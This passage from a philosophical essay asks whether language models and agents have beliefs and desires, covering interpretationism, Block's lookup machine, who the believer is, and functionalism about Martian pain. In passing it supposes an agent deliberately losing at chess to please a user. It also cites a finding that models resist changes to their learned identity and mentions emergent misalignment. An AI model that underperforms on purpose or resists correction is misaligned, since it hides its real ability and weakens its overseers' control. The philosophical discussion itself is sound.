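This is why Goldstein and Levinstein's doubts about goals leave them undecided about belief too. They don't think it matters that a chatbot can only write, because a person who could act only through text would still have beliefs and desires. They count the ultimatum game, among others, as evidence of goals. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. In a study they cite, an early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had already played the responder.

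The 2026 version of their paper adds coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. Such an agent breaks a request into steps, writes the code, tests it and tries something else if the test fails. It is natural to say that the agent believes the error is in a certain file and intends to fix it. Goldstein and Levinstein still have doubts, because the user supplies the agent's goal, each session starts without memories of the last, and the agent's behaviour may come from a patchwork of training and instructions with no clear order of priority.

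The first two doubts seem weaker than the third. An employee's goals often come from somebody else too, and people who forget a conversation still had beliefs during it. But if an agent is such a patchwork that predicting it requires knowing its training history, the developer's instructions and the user's exact wording, then attributing desires to it doesn't make prediction much easier.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, are more confident about language models that have been given a memory and a planning routine. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, whose inhabitants ran on GPT-3.5. One inhabitant had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met every other resident, invited them and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that little besides the party connects these conversations, and conclude that on any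 viable form of interpretationism, such agents have beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing goals to ordinary chatbots. A small change in wording can produce very different behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting goal. They suggest that each session may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem, or that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all this varied behaviour.

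These replies can lead to different predictions. Suppose the user mentions during the chess game that they would love to win for once. An agent that wants to win will keep playing as before, while one that wants to please may start losing on purpose. Often no such test is available, and both attributions may predict the behaviour equally well. Dennett accepted that in such a case there might be no further fact about which was right.

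Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) also start from interpretationism. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes them as looking for entities whose behaviour one can predict with a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires. The predictions should be accurate, cover a lot of behaviour and be easy enough to work out. Goldstein and Lederman think a model as a whole fails this test because it behaves too differently from one context to another. Knowing that a chatbot passes the test isn't enough to tell whether it wants to win, to please or to play a part well, or how far ahead it plans.

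### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems to refute any view of this kind. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of a certain length. Each time the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as an intelligent person, and one could predict its replies by attributing beliefs to it. Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, only that of its programmers.

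Nobody could build this machine. Even if users could type only 100 words, from a vocabulary of 10,000, the table would have to cover 10,000<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>400</sup>, different inputs, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The reply closest to Dennett's outlook is that anything that fits into our universe and converses this well must do something cleverer than look up replies, so good conversation remains excellent evidence of a mind. But Block's point was about what it is to be intelligent, and an imaginary machine is enough to make that point.

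Another reply adds a condition, because without one even a thermometer might have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish "pure" interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs if we can interpret it as having them, from "supplemented" interpretationism, which also requires certain background conditions. Dennett required that attributing beliefs explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does.

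That excludes thermometers, which are easy to predict from their design, but it is less clear that it excludes Block's machine. The machine looks up its replies in a table, so predicting what it will say from its design requires the table, while someone who attributes beliefs to it can mostly do without it. To exclude the machine, an interpretationist would have to rule out stored replies directly, which makes how the behaviour is produced matter. A critic can then ask why behaviour learned by imitating people should not be ruled out too. An interpretationist could instead accept that the machine has beliefs, since a table of that size would be so strange that our intuitions about it may be unreliable.

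Language models fit easily into our universe, so they can't be Block's machine, but they might still rely on memorised answers and shallow tricks more often than they appear to. Goldstein and Levinstein describe two small networks that did more than this. One, trained to add numbers on a clock face, first memorised its training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method and dropped the memorised answers. The other, Othello-GPT, was trained only on games that began with three of Othello's four possible opening moves, and it played just as well after the fourth. Both experiments show that training can produce something better than a table of memorised answers, but they don't show how often a large chatbot uses it.

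### Concepts that tolerate a different mechanism

Even if the mechanism doesn't matter for belief, it may matter for other states, such as pain. An actor who isn't in pain can grimace so convincingly that attributing pain to him predicts his every movement. Shevlin's distinction between shallow and deep concepts gives a reason to treat belief and pain differently.

Belief and desire are shallow because we often attribute them based on what someone does over months or years, whatever mechanism produces that behaviour. A friend who avoids meat and campaigns against factory farms believes that eating meat is wrong, even while asleep. Shevlin also imagines aliens with cities and art but nothing like our emotions, moods or bodily sensations. We might need new words for much of their psychology, but it is hard to see how we could understand them at all without attributing beliefs and desires to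 them. Language models should therefore count as having beliefs and desires if their behaviour is stable enough.

Boredom is a shallower state than one might expect. Shevlin suggests that it might consist of getting less stimulation than one expects or prefers. A machine could fairly be called bored if it measured how much it was learning from a task and switched to other tasks when that amount fell too low. He doesn't claim that any existing system is bored.

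Pain and nausea are at the other end. A system would need to closely copy the relevant human or animal processes to have them, and a chatbot that complains of a headache does not copy them. Shevlin also counts emotions as deep, which would include fear. On this view, a model that avoids a threat and writes anxious sentences about it would only be behaving as if it were afraid. But much of what people predict by attributing fear, such as caution and hasty decisions, depends only on fear's causal role, which a "functional emotion" in Anthropic's sense could play in a model.

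Whether a system has beliefs may look like a question about words. Shevlin quotes, and largely agrees with, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether a computer can think is no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and engineers learn nothing from the difference. But Shevlin thinks the everyday concepts still matter, because people who ask whether a companion app understands them want an answer in those terms, and a technical report on the app's architecture wouldn't give them one.

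One can also dispute that belief is shallow. According to the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, people acquire beliefs automatically, feel bad when evidence contradicts them, and hold them more strongly over time even without new support. If a state must behave this way to be a belief, language models probably have no beliefs. Shevlin answers that this requirement may be right for a science of human belief, but that someone studying intelligent systems in general could look for a broader kind of state that humans and language models share. Calling belief shallow is thus close to accepting interpretationism about it, and will not persuade anyone who rejects that view. The distinction is most useful for showing that one can accept interpretationism about belief without accepting it about pain.

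### Counting the believers

With people it is usually obvious who has a belief, but with language models it isn't. Suppose Anna and Ben ask the same model whether a particular painting is genuine. Anna uploads the sales records, which have a forty-year gap, and the assistant concludes that the painting is a forgery. Ben uploads a laboratory report on the pigments, and the assistant concludes that it is genuine. The assistant keeps to its conclusion throughout each hour-long conversation, advising Anna not to buy the painting and helping Ben insure it for its full value.

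If the believer is the model itself, meaning the network defined by its weights, then there is one believer, and it seems to hold that the painting is both forged and genuine. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, rejects this answer. The weights stay the same throughout Anna's hour, so they can't be what changed its mind when it read the sales records. (Chalmers speaks of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if one can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. The term leaves open whether these are real beliefs.)

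The hardware is no better a candidate for what holds the beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin explain that a provider may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. If the hardware held the beliefs, the number of believers would depend on internet traffic, and one chip might hold both opinions about the painting.

A third candidate is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares it to the shopping cart on a website. The cart has no machine of its own, but it is real enough for a customer to fill it and come back to it. On this view, Anna and Ben are talking to two different believers, which disagree because they have seen different evidence, as two human experts might.

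Providers sometimes switch models during a conversation, for instance when a question needs more reasoning. A new model means a new virtual instance, so Anna would have been talking to two believers in turn. Chalmers prefers to count the whole sequence of instances as one believer, which he calls a thread, because each instance continues the previous one's conversation.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything lasts through a conversation in the way a mind does. He argues that only the transcript and the use of similar weights connect one step to the next, and that this is too little. Beckmann and Butlin reply that he overlooks how the network reads a text. For every token, each layer stores a set of numbers that the network can use when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links (8 in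 each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin also take this as support for the virtual instance over the thread. Birch could answer that the same model can recompute all those numbers from the transcript, so they add nothing to what the transcript and the weights already determine. An interpretationist doesn't have to settle this argument, because if the model that takes over Anna's conversation still advises her not to buy, attributing the same belief to the whole thread keeps predicting what she will read.

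Beckmann and Butlin themselves introduce two further candidates for the believer, a persona within one conversation and a persona that the model produces across many. They point to emergent misalignment and to research that has found directions in a network's internal activity corresponding to character traits. They don't choose between these candidates and the virtual instance. The differences show up if Anna's conversation switches to another model, or if she talks the assistant into becoming a quite different character.

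| What has the beliefs | Anna and Ben as described | If Anna's conversation switches models | If Anna's assistant changes character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The hardware | Depends on traffic | Depends on traffic | Depends on traffic |
| The virtual instance | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| The thread | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A persona in one conversation | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A persona across a model's conversations | 1 | 2 | 2 |

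Goldstein and Lederman's criteria help us choose. They warn against slicing a system too finely. If every reply had its own believer, no believer would ever contradict itself, but knowing what one of them believed wouldn't help us predict the next reply. For the same reason, treating each session as a separate agent solves the problem of instability only if behaviour within a session is stable. For opinions about the painting, the conversation (as a virtual instance or a thread) seems the right size. But suppose Anna wants to know whether the assistant would help her forge the missing records. The best guide is how the Assistant behaves with everyone, so it is better to attribute values to a persona that spans conversations. Beckmann and Butlin allow that no single answer may be right for every purpose.

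Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) ask what an AI system takes itself to be. A model could coherently identify with its weights, one conversation, a persona, or a series of models, and it often picks up cues from the user about which to adopt. Telling it to adopt a different identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. This agrees with Hao and Ho's finding that models mostly resist changes to whatever they have learned to identify with.

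An interpretationist has to take a system's idea of itself into account, because it affects the behaviour that the attributions are meant to predict. Suppose Anna shows her assistant a copy of Ben's conversation, in which his assistant said the opposite about the same painting. If her assistant identifies only with her conversation, it may treat the copy as a second opinion from somebody else. If it identifies with the persona, it may conclude that it has told two people opposite things and try to work out which of them it should correct.

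## The view that a science of mind must hold for artificial minds

Interpretationism tells us when a system has beliefs. It leaves open whether the beliefs of a person, an octopus and a chatbot follow any of the same laws. On the generality view, a science of mind should look for laws that cover all three. The argument for this is short:

1. A science states laws about kinds of things, and not about the particular cases in which people first noticed them.
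2. Minds are a functional kind. What makes something a mind is how its states affect one another and its behaviour, whatever it consists of and wherever it came from.
3. So the laws of a science of mind should cover every system with that kind of organisation, including artificial ones.

Gravity shows what the argument asks for. Near the surface of a planet or moon with mass *M* and radius *R*, a falling object speeds up at the rate

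$$g = \frac{GM}{R^2}$$

where *G* is the same everywhere. For the Earth this comes to about 9.8 metres per second every second, and for the Moon to about 1.6. A cup that falls two metres therefore lands after about 0.6 seconds on the Earth and 1.6 seconds on the Moon. People who had never left the Earth might take the figure of 9.8 for a law of nature, and it would serve them perfectly well, but it depends on how big and heavy the Earth is. A supporter of the generality view may suspect that much of what we know about minds is like the figure of 9.8.

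### Weak and strong generality

Weak generality requires a theory to apply to every mind and to treat humans as one setting of its variables, as the Earth is one setting of *M* and *R*. Strong generality requires the same regularities to appear in every mind. For example, people tend to dislike losing £10 more than they like gaining £10. A weakly general theory might attribute this to some fact about human lives and predict that a different sort of mind won't share it. Under strong generality, the tendency belongs to the science of mind only if every mind shares it.

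The argument above supports only weak generality. A law can apply to a system and imply that it will behave quite unlike us, just as the law of gravity applies to the Moon even though the Moon doesn't fall to the ground. Some psychologists have nevertheless looked for strong regularities, such as Roger Shepard's law of how creatures extend what they have learned about one thing to similar things.

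A theory can achieve weak generality merely by having so many variables that it fits anything. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) mention the free energy principle, according to which the basic motivation of every system that interacts with its surroundings, living or not, is to reduce uncertainty. To tell us anything about people in particular, the principle has to be combined with further facts about people. The law of gravity also needs further facts to make specific predictions, but astronomers can work out the Moon's mass and radius without dropping anything there. A general theory of mind would likewise need a way to find the values of its variables for an artificial system before predicting what that system will do.

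### From octopuses to possible minds

In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the octopus to argue that pain is not a physical state of the brain. If it were, mammals, reptiles and octopuses in pain would all have to share a physical state that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam admitted that such a state might exist, since octopuses and mammals have evolved almost identical eyes from different kinds of cells. But the brain-state theory is supposed to cover every mental state, so it fails if even one that octopuses and mammals share, such as hunger, is physically different in the two.

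Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, which we can define with a machine table. For each combination of internal state and sensory input, the table gives the probability of each action and each next state. Here is part of a table for hunger, with invented numbers.

| State | Food in reach? | What may happen | Rat | Octopus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Yes | Eats and becomes full | 0.9 | 0.7 |
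| Hungry | No | Searches and stays hungry | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Full | Yes | Ignores the food and stays full | 0.9 | 0.8 |

To be hungry is to be in whichever state has these links to food, eating and fullness. For pain, Putnam required something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage and whose signals the creature strongly wants to avoid. Nothing in this mentions nerves. (He also added a condition to stop a swarm of bees from counting as one thing in pain.)

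He hoped that psychologists would find laws that hold for all species or, failing that, a common form for each species' laws. The first is close to strong generality and the second to weak generality. The rat and the octopus have different numbers in the table but share its rows, which are the common form. They also share a rough law, that hungry animals usually eat when they can.

That law is less of a discovery than it looks because, as Putnam points out, we wouldn't call an animal thirsty unless it tried to drink and stopped when it had drunk enough. Some regularities hold for every species only because we wouldn't use the word for an animal that didn't fit them. It would be a real discovery if thirsty animals of every species turned out to take more risks. Likewise, if we say that an assistant wants something only when it works towards it, we haven't discovered anything when we find that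 assistants, like people, work towards what they want.

Jerry Fodor's "Special Sciences" (1974) argued that a science can have laws about things with nothing physical in common. One of his examples was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If a pure silver coin and a debased one buy the same loaf, people spend the debased one and keep the pure one. The law is about monetary exchanges, which people have made with strings of shells, banknotes and cheques. Economists can state it without a term from physics that covers all of these. Fodor thought psychology could relate to the brain in the same way, though Ned Block and Jaegwon Kim have questioned whether there can be laws about kinds of things that vary so much physically.

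In 1976 the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed a law of this sort. They claimed that being a physical symbol system, roughly a machine that builds, copies and changes structures of symbols, is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. They counted people and suitably programmed computers as examples. Language models challenge this claim because they handle a very wide range of tasks by transforming long lists of numbers. Either they contain symbol systems in some less obvious form, or intelligence doesn't require such systems.

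Dietrich and colleagues note that Newell and Simon, in the same lecture, described AI research as a way to understand human intelligence by replicating it. Dietrich and colleagues think AI researchers have often confused human intelligence with general intelligence. They doubt that humans have general intelligence, because people have failed for generations to solve many ethical and political problems. They also say that nobody knows how human the psychology of a generally intelligent system would have to be.

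In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, Aaron Sloman (1984) proposed surveying the mental skills of animals and machines, and the software-like designs that produce them. He rejected the idea of a single line between things with minds and things without. He later paired this space of designs with a space of niches, which are sets of requirements a design might have to meet. He thought many designs could succeed, each with its own trade-offs, and that both spaces probably contained sharp breaks. Such breaks would make a science of mind harder than a science of gravity. Physicists can extend a law from one planet to the next because mass and radius vary smoothly, but a law of mind might hold for every design on one side of a break and none on the other.

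Other writers study the whole space of possible minds. In *The Foundations of Psychology*, the computer scientist Jon Doyle describes a "rational psychology" of all possible organisations for minds, using almost nothing from modern psychology. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats minds as software, uses this to prove that there are infinitely many, and proposes a field called intellectology to study them. An essay on the website Read the Sequences shows all of humanity as a tiny dot on a map of possible minds.

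The map is a good reason to doubt strong generality, since regularities that hold within the dot needn't hold outside it, but it isn't an objection to weak generality. There could be infinitely many planets, and one law would still cover them because they differ in the same few respects. The general theorist therefore has to find the few respects in which minds differ.

The biologist Michael Levin suggests some variables for comparing cells, tissues, robots and animals in a framework he calls Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (2022). One variable is how far the largest goal a system can pursue extends in space and time. A bacterium pursues sugar nearby, while a person can work for something that will happen after their death. Another is what it takes to change the system's behaviour. People have to alter a clock's parts, but they can reset a thermostat, train a dog and reason with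 a person. The two variables seem to rise together in these familiar cases, but they may not in a chatbot. A user can correct its mistake by giving reasons, yet its goals may reach no further than the end of the conversation. Asking only how much the chatbot resembles a person would miss this combination.

### Belief as resemblance to the speaker

A general theory could include belief and desire among its variables. In 1983 the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that they are unsuitable, because we ascribe a belief to someone by comparing that person with ourselves.

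*A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, analyzes what someone does when she says, "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury." On this account, the speaker says that Andrea has a belief and also performs a short skit by uttering the words "lead floats on mercury" herself. She claims that Andrea's state resembles the state that would normally have caused those words if she had said them sincerely.

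Stich speaks of resemblance rather than sameness because of cases like that of Mrs. T, whom he based on a real patient. She was a young woman when President McKinley was assassinated in 1901, and it shocked her deeply. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death, she could still answer at once that McKinley had been assassinated, but she couldn't say whether assassinated people die, or whether she was dead herself. Stich thinks that by then she no longer believed that McKinley had been assassinated, though there was no moment when she stopped believing it, because her belief had gradually become less like ours.

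How similar two things are also depends on why one is asking. The Soviet Union was more like Canada than Cuba in climate, but more like Cuba in politics. Similarly, a quiz-show producer might say that little Alice knows that E = mc² because she would get the question right, while a physics teacher who wanted her to use the equation would say she doesn't.

Stich distinguishes three ways in which beliefs can be alike. They have causal-pattern similarity if they have similar causes and effects. They have ideological similarity if they belong to similar networks of other beliefs. Mrs. T had lost this network, although she could still say the words that expressed the belief. Beliefs have reference similarity if the words that would express them refer to the same things.

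Descriptions of belief work less well the less the believer resembles the speaker. When Fido barks at the foot of an oak, we naturally say he believes that the squirrel is up the tree. This no longer sounds right once somebody mentions that Fido doesn't know squirrels are animals and would bark just as hard at a machine that looked and smelled like one. We may have no sentence that fits the beliefs of people whose reasoning has broken down, or who disagree with us about nearly everything. Stich's explanation is that folk psychology developed where such people were rare, so it didn't need to cover them.

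Stich concluded that the everyday notion of belief has no place in a mature cognitive science, because ascriptions of belief are vague and vary with the context and the person making them. In *Replies to Critics*, he adds that we sometimes ascribe the same belief to Einstein, a brain-damaged person and a dog, even though their states are very different. To explain behaviour, a science needs to classify states by their causes and effects.

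For a general science, the worst of these faults is that ascriptions depend on who makes them. Imagine a thermometer that shows how much hotter things are than whoever is holding it. Healthy people all have about the same body temperature, so they could use it for years without noticing that the readings depend on the holder. They would discover this if they compared their readings with those from a holder with a different body temperature, such as a lizard.

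There is some evidence on whether Stich was right about how people ascribe beliefs. Watt (1998), in *Seeing things as people*, reports that the few existing studies found a close link between how similar to themselves people judged something to be and how much mental ability they ascribed to it. Hewson, however, found that people tend to identify beliefs narrowly, by what goes on inside the believer, which would bring the everyday notion nearer to what a science needs. Stich later came to distrust his method, which relied on his own intuitions and those of a few colleagues and graduate students.

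### What resemblance would explain

If Stich is right, the concept of belief should apply easily to language models. They learned from our writing, so when an assistant says something about squirrels, it can go on to say much the same things we would. It can explain that squirrels are mammals and that assassinated people die. In ideological similarity, it is far closer to us than Fido is, and closer than Mrs. T was at the end. It also uses words from our own linguistic community. It differs from us most in causal pattern, since it has no hunger and learns very differently, but these differences seldom matter in a conversation about squirrels.

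This connects the inheritance view to the case against everyday concepts. If models resemble us because they learned from us, and ascribing beliefs to a system measures how much it resembles us, then each success in predicting a language model from its beliefs shows that one more system resembles us, but not that belief is a useful variable for describing minds unlike ours.

Artificial minds can resemble human ones by design as well as through training on human text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the simulated town of Smallville, where each inhabitant has a file, in ordinary English, that records its goals and observations. The surrounding program has the language model pick out the relevant entries, draw general conclusions from them and plan the day, and it adds the conclusions and plans to the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that this kind of architecture is familiar from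 folk psychology. But programmers designed it, so when folk psychology correctly predicts what an inhabitant will do, this is partly because the programmers followed a similar plan. Smallville still shows that a system organised in this way can work.

By 1996 Stich had softened his conclusion and considered the question open. He had known little about whole branches of psychology, such as research on biases in judgement and on how children come to understand minds, where researchers constantly talk of beliefs and desires and are making good progress. He finds it puzzling that they succeed with a concept as defective as belief. The thermometer suggests a possible answer. In these branches humans study other humans, so the distance between the observer and the observed hardly changes. Agreement seems harder to reach where it does change; Stich notes, for instance, that psychologists disagree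 about whether infants have beliefs about how objects move. If so, the success of human psychology is only weak evidence that the concept of belief will be useful in a science of artificial minds.

Bogdan (2015) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that common-sense psychology is a practice by which people gather, use and share information about members of their own species, and was never an early theory of the mind. If he is right, its failures on other kinds of minds are not a fault, but it is also not a suitable basis for a general science of mind.

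### Keeping belief and removing the human parts

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue instead that we should keep the concepts in existing theories of meaning and belief but remove the details specific to humans. They grant that these theories are full of such details, because philosophers developed them by thinking about humans.

In Saul Kripke's account of names, somebody gives a thing a name, and each later speaker uses it intending to refer to whatever the previous speaker referred to. A program that scores loan applicants has no such intentions, so if we take the account literally, its outputs can't refer to anybody. Cappelen and Dever would ask what the intentions achieve, which is to keep a name attached to the same person as it passes from one speaker to the next. In a bank's computer, an account number might do that. The intention would then be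 specific to humans, as the figure of 9.8 m/s² for gravitational acceleration is specific to Earth, and its function would be part of the general law.

Frances Egan's work, which Stich discusses in his replies, offers some support for this view. Egan says that in computational models of vision, the content of an internal state depends on which features of the surroundings it tracks. Mrs. T's memory loss and the beliefs of whoever was studying her would make little or no difference to that content. So at least some attributions of content don't depend on the subject resembling the speaker. But Stich also cites Robert Cummins, who thinks this notion of content differs from the everyday one. Cappelen and Dever's method might likewise end with something that deserves a new name.

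It is also hard to know which parts to remove. *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) treats the ways people acquire and keep beliefs as part of what belief is, so removing them as human peculiarities would remove belief as well. At the other extreme, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that some theories set such weak conditions for belief that even a simple program trained by reinforcement could meet them, provided it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals. Comparing minds that differ in many ways would help us decide what to remove. Comparing people with octopuses would be more useful than comparing people with language models, because the models may have picked up our peculiarities.

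### How psychologists would proceed

Suppose a bank's neural network gives a woman called Rosa a low credit score, and a psychologist of machines has to explain it.

If she followed Stich's 1983 advice, she would chart the network's internal states, what triggers each one, how they interact and what they lead to, without saying that the network believes Rosa will default. Stich thought the cognitive psychology of the 1970s and early 1980s already worked this way, whatever its practitioners said, and was really "a kind of logical syntax". Such a chart is supposed to be free of the observer's own beliefs, which would make it suitable for comparing a network with a rat.

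A chart of this kind, however, may not show what the states are about. Fodor imagined two programs, one simulating the Six-Day War of 1967 and the other a game of chess, that are identical once translated into the machine's own language. The machine goes through the same steps in both cases, so the steps don't show whether it is dealing with tanks or bishops. Aydede (1993), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, argues that Stich's syntactic psychology is also just as vague and observer-relative as the kind it was meant to replace. This might happen because the psychologist, to say that the bank's network and another network are in the same state, has to match up their charts, which will never be quite alike, and so has to judge resemblance again.

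To find out what Rosa's score means, a psychologist who followed Cappelen and Dever would look at what the network learned from, perhaps records of who had repaid their loans, and at what its internal states respond to now. The psychologist might find that the score mainly tracks how many of Rosa's neighbours had defaulted. Unlike a chart of unlabelled states, that finding would give Rosa something to dispute.

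But even after removing the human parts from a theory of meaning, the psychologist would still have to decide whether the score is about Rosa's reliability and often wrong, or about her neighbourhood and usually right. Stich raised the same difficulty about Fido, a dog. He suggested the word "furrel" for everything that Fido can't tell from a squirrel, and asked whether a dog that chases a furrel up a tree is mistaken about a squirrel or correct about a furrel.

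Watt would have psychologists study the observers as well. He rejects Stich's conclusion because he thinks scientists can't stop using common-sense psychology, but he wants them to learn how it affects their judgements. One could ask people of very different ages and backgrounds what the bank's network believes about Rosa. If their answers varied with their own beliefs about money and neighbourhoods, that would support Stich's claim that the observer is part of the measurement. Belief would look more like a variable that a general science could use if they all gave the same answer, even though the system resembled none of them.

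## The view that psychology is a science of particular kinds of creature

Psychologists may not need a variable that also covers a bank's network. A kidney and a dialysis machine both clean blood, but human physiology is not considered incomplete because it leaves the machine to engineers. What physiologists find in one person usually holds for the next, because people inherit nearly the same organs, which grow and fail in similar ways. Psychology may be in the same position. It would then only have to explain how people, or animals with related brains, remember, fear and decide.

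Someone who knows only that falling objects on Earth speed up by 9.8 metres per second every second doesn't know why the figure is 9.8. A physiologist's explanation of the kidney has no comparable gap. A kidney concentrates urine by pumping salt into the tissue around its tubules, which draws water out of them, and this explanation would be no better if it also applied to robots.

The explanation does rest on a general law. Water moves towards the saltier side of any membrane that lets water through but not salt, in a kidney or in a factory. But physiologists borrow that law from chemistry, and psychologists could likewise borrow laws from statistics or control engineering without widening their own subject. The disagreement is about whether any laws that hold for very different systems are still laws about memory, fear or belief.

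### Too many minds or too few

A science that covers only humans need not imply that only humans have minds, but it is easy to infer the second from the first. Block argued in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) that functionalists can hardly define mental states without either attributing minds to things that lack them or denying minds to things that have them.

One way to define pain is to take its causal role from common sense. In Block's toy version, skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and makes people say "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. To remove the mental words, we replace "pain" and "worry" with *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub>, which can stand for any two states at all. If *T*(*F*<sub>1</sub>, *F*<sub>2</sub>) says that these states have the causes and effects just listed, the definition is

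$$x \text{ is in pain} \iff \exists F_1\, \exists F_2\, \big[\,T(F_1, F_2) \text{ and } x \text{ is in } F_1\,\big]$$

A machine with artificial skin, a movable brow and a recording of "ouch" could satisfy this without feeling anything. A fuller theory would exclude that machine, but Block describes another with a body like yours and a hollow head, where a crowd of little men watch lights connected to the sense organs. Each man has one simple job. For example, if the card on the wall shows a G and a certain light comes on, he presses a certain button and changes the card to an M. With enough men and the right instructions, the body behaves just as you do. Block doubts that it feels pain, and calls a theory that gives it a mind too "liberal".

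Functionalists can instead take the role from scientific psychology, with whatever memory stores, searches and comparisons researchers find in human beings. Something that only behaves like a human would then no longer qualify, but neither would the Martians Block imagines. We trade with them, enjoy their films and read their scientific journals, and they seem no stranger to us than other people do. Then psychologists from both planets compare their findings and learn that the two species work in very different ways. Perhaps Martians are born with abilities that humans have to learn, or use a lot of memory to reduce computation where humans do the reverse. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that Martians don't think.

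He considered one possible solution, a "universal psychology". Researchers would begin with all the creatures that intuitively seem to have minds and look for laws that fit most of them, perhaps replacing belief with a family of belief-like concepts. He didn't know whether this was possible, and he expected the result to depend somewhat on which creatures people discovered first. That is a practical worry if the first creatures discovered are chatbots, which may share human habits only because they learned from us.

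Block's charge of chauvinism applies to definitions of the mind, and a science of human minds doesn't have to define the mind. A psychologist can study only human memory without denying that Martians have minds. Block also argued, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, his 1981 paper about a machine that looks up its replies, that it isn't chauvinist to care how a system produces its behaviour. One can refuse to call that machine intelligent without requiring everything intelligent to work as humans do.

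### Pain relative to a population

If each species has its own psychology, we still need a reason to use the word "pain" for both a human state and a Martian one. David Lewis offered one in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980). His Martian's pain has the usual causes and effects, but it consists of cavities swelling in the Martian's feet. Lewis also imagined a human madman who has the same brain state as other people in pain, but with unusual causes and effects. Exercise on an empty stomach causes it, and it makes him snap his fingers and think about mathematics. Lewis wanted a theory on which both the Martian and the madman are in pain.

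Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* that, on this theory, a state is pain for a population if, with few exceptions, it has the typical causes and effects of pain in members of that population. An individual is in pain if it is in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. If pain for humans is the firing of certain nerve fibres, the madman is in pain whenever those fibres fire in him, however he behaves.

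Lewis used four tests to choose the appropriate population: whether it is human, whether the individual belongs to it, whether the individual is typical of it, and whether it is a natural kind, such as a species. Alward applies these tests to a mad Martian, whose feet swell from unusual causes and with unusual effects, and finds that three populations tie.

| Population | Human? | Does the mad Martian belong to it? | Is the mad Martian typical of it? | Natural kind? |
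|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Martians | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mad Martians | No | Yes | Yes | No |

An ordinary robot also produces a tie. It is a typical member of the population of similar robots, but that population is neither human nor a natural kind, while the human population is both. If humans were the appropriate population, no robot without nerve fibres could be in pain. Giving more weight to being typical would solve this, but Alward thinks the case of the human madman requires the opposite weighting.

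Lewis applied the same idea to beliefs and desires. His earlier account of how to work out what a man called Karl believes and wants started from the physical facts about Karl alone. Lewis (1983) corrected this in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, because it would be right only if Karl were the only one of his kind.

For a language model, the population might be all of its conversations. If the representation of desperation that Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview led only to a limerick in one conversation, it could still count as desperation on Lewis's account, because of what it usually does in other conversations. If each conversation were its own population, we would have no grounds for calling the representation desperation in that one.

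Schwitzgebel (2011), in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*, draws an uncomfortable conclusion from this kind of view. On Lewis's account, a man is in pain if he has the state that is pain for most people, even if that state plays the role of hunger in him. He could end his pain by killing everyone in whom the state plays its usual role. He would then be typical of the people left alive, so his pain would have become hunger although nothing in his body had changed. A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog suggested that the dead could still count as part of the population that determines what is typical. Schwitzgebel answered that a person's pain would then depend on distant events that had left no trace in the brain.

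Biologists classify organs in much the way Lewis classifies mental states. A heart too deformed to pump is still a heart because of what hearts do in other members of the species. So the account seems to suit a psychologist who wants to sort states into kinds better than someone who wants to know whether the madman is suffering. But at the end of "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", Lewis denies that these are separate questions, because he thinks that having pain and feeling pain are the same thing.

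### Jade and pain

Even if a human and a Martian are both in pain, a psychologist who has studied only humans may have no idea what the Martian will do. *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) argues for this by comparing pain to jade.

Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures, though people once took it for one. If millions of pieces of jade had all been green, and all turned out to be jadeite, we would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about the color of nephrite. Kim concludes that "jade is green" is not a real law, because if it were, each green piece would make it more likely that the next piece of jade was green, whichever mineral it was.

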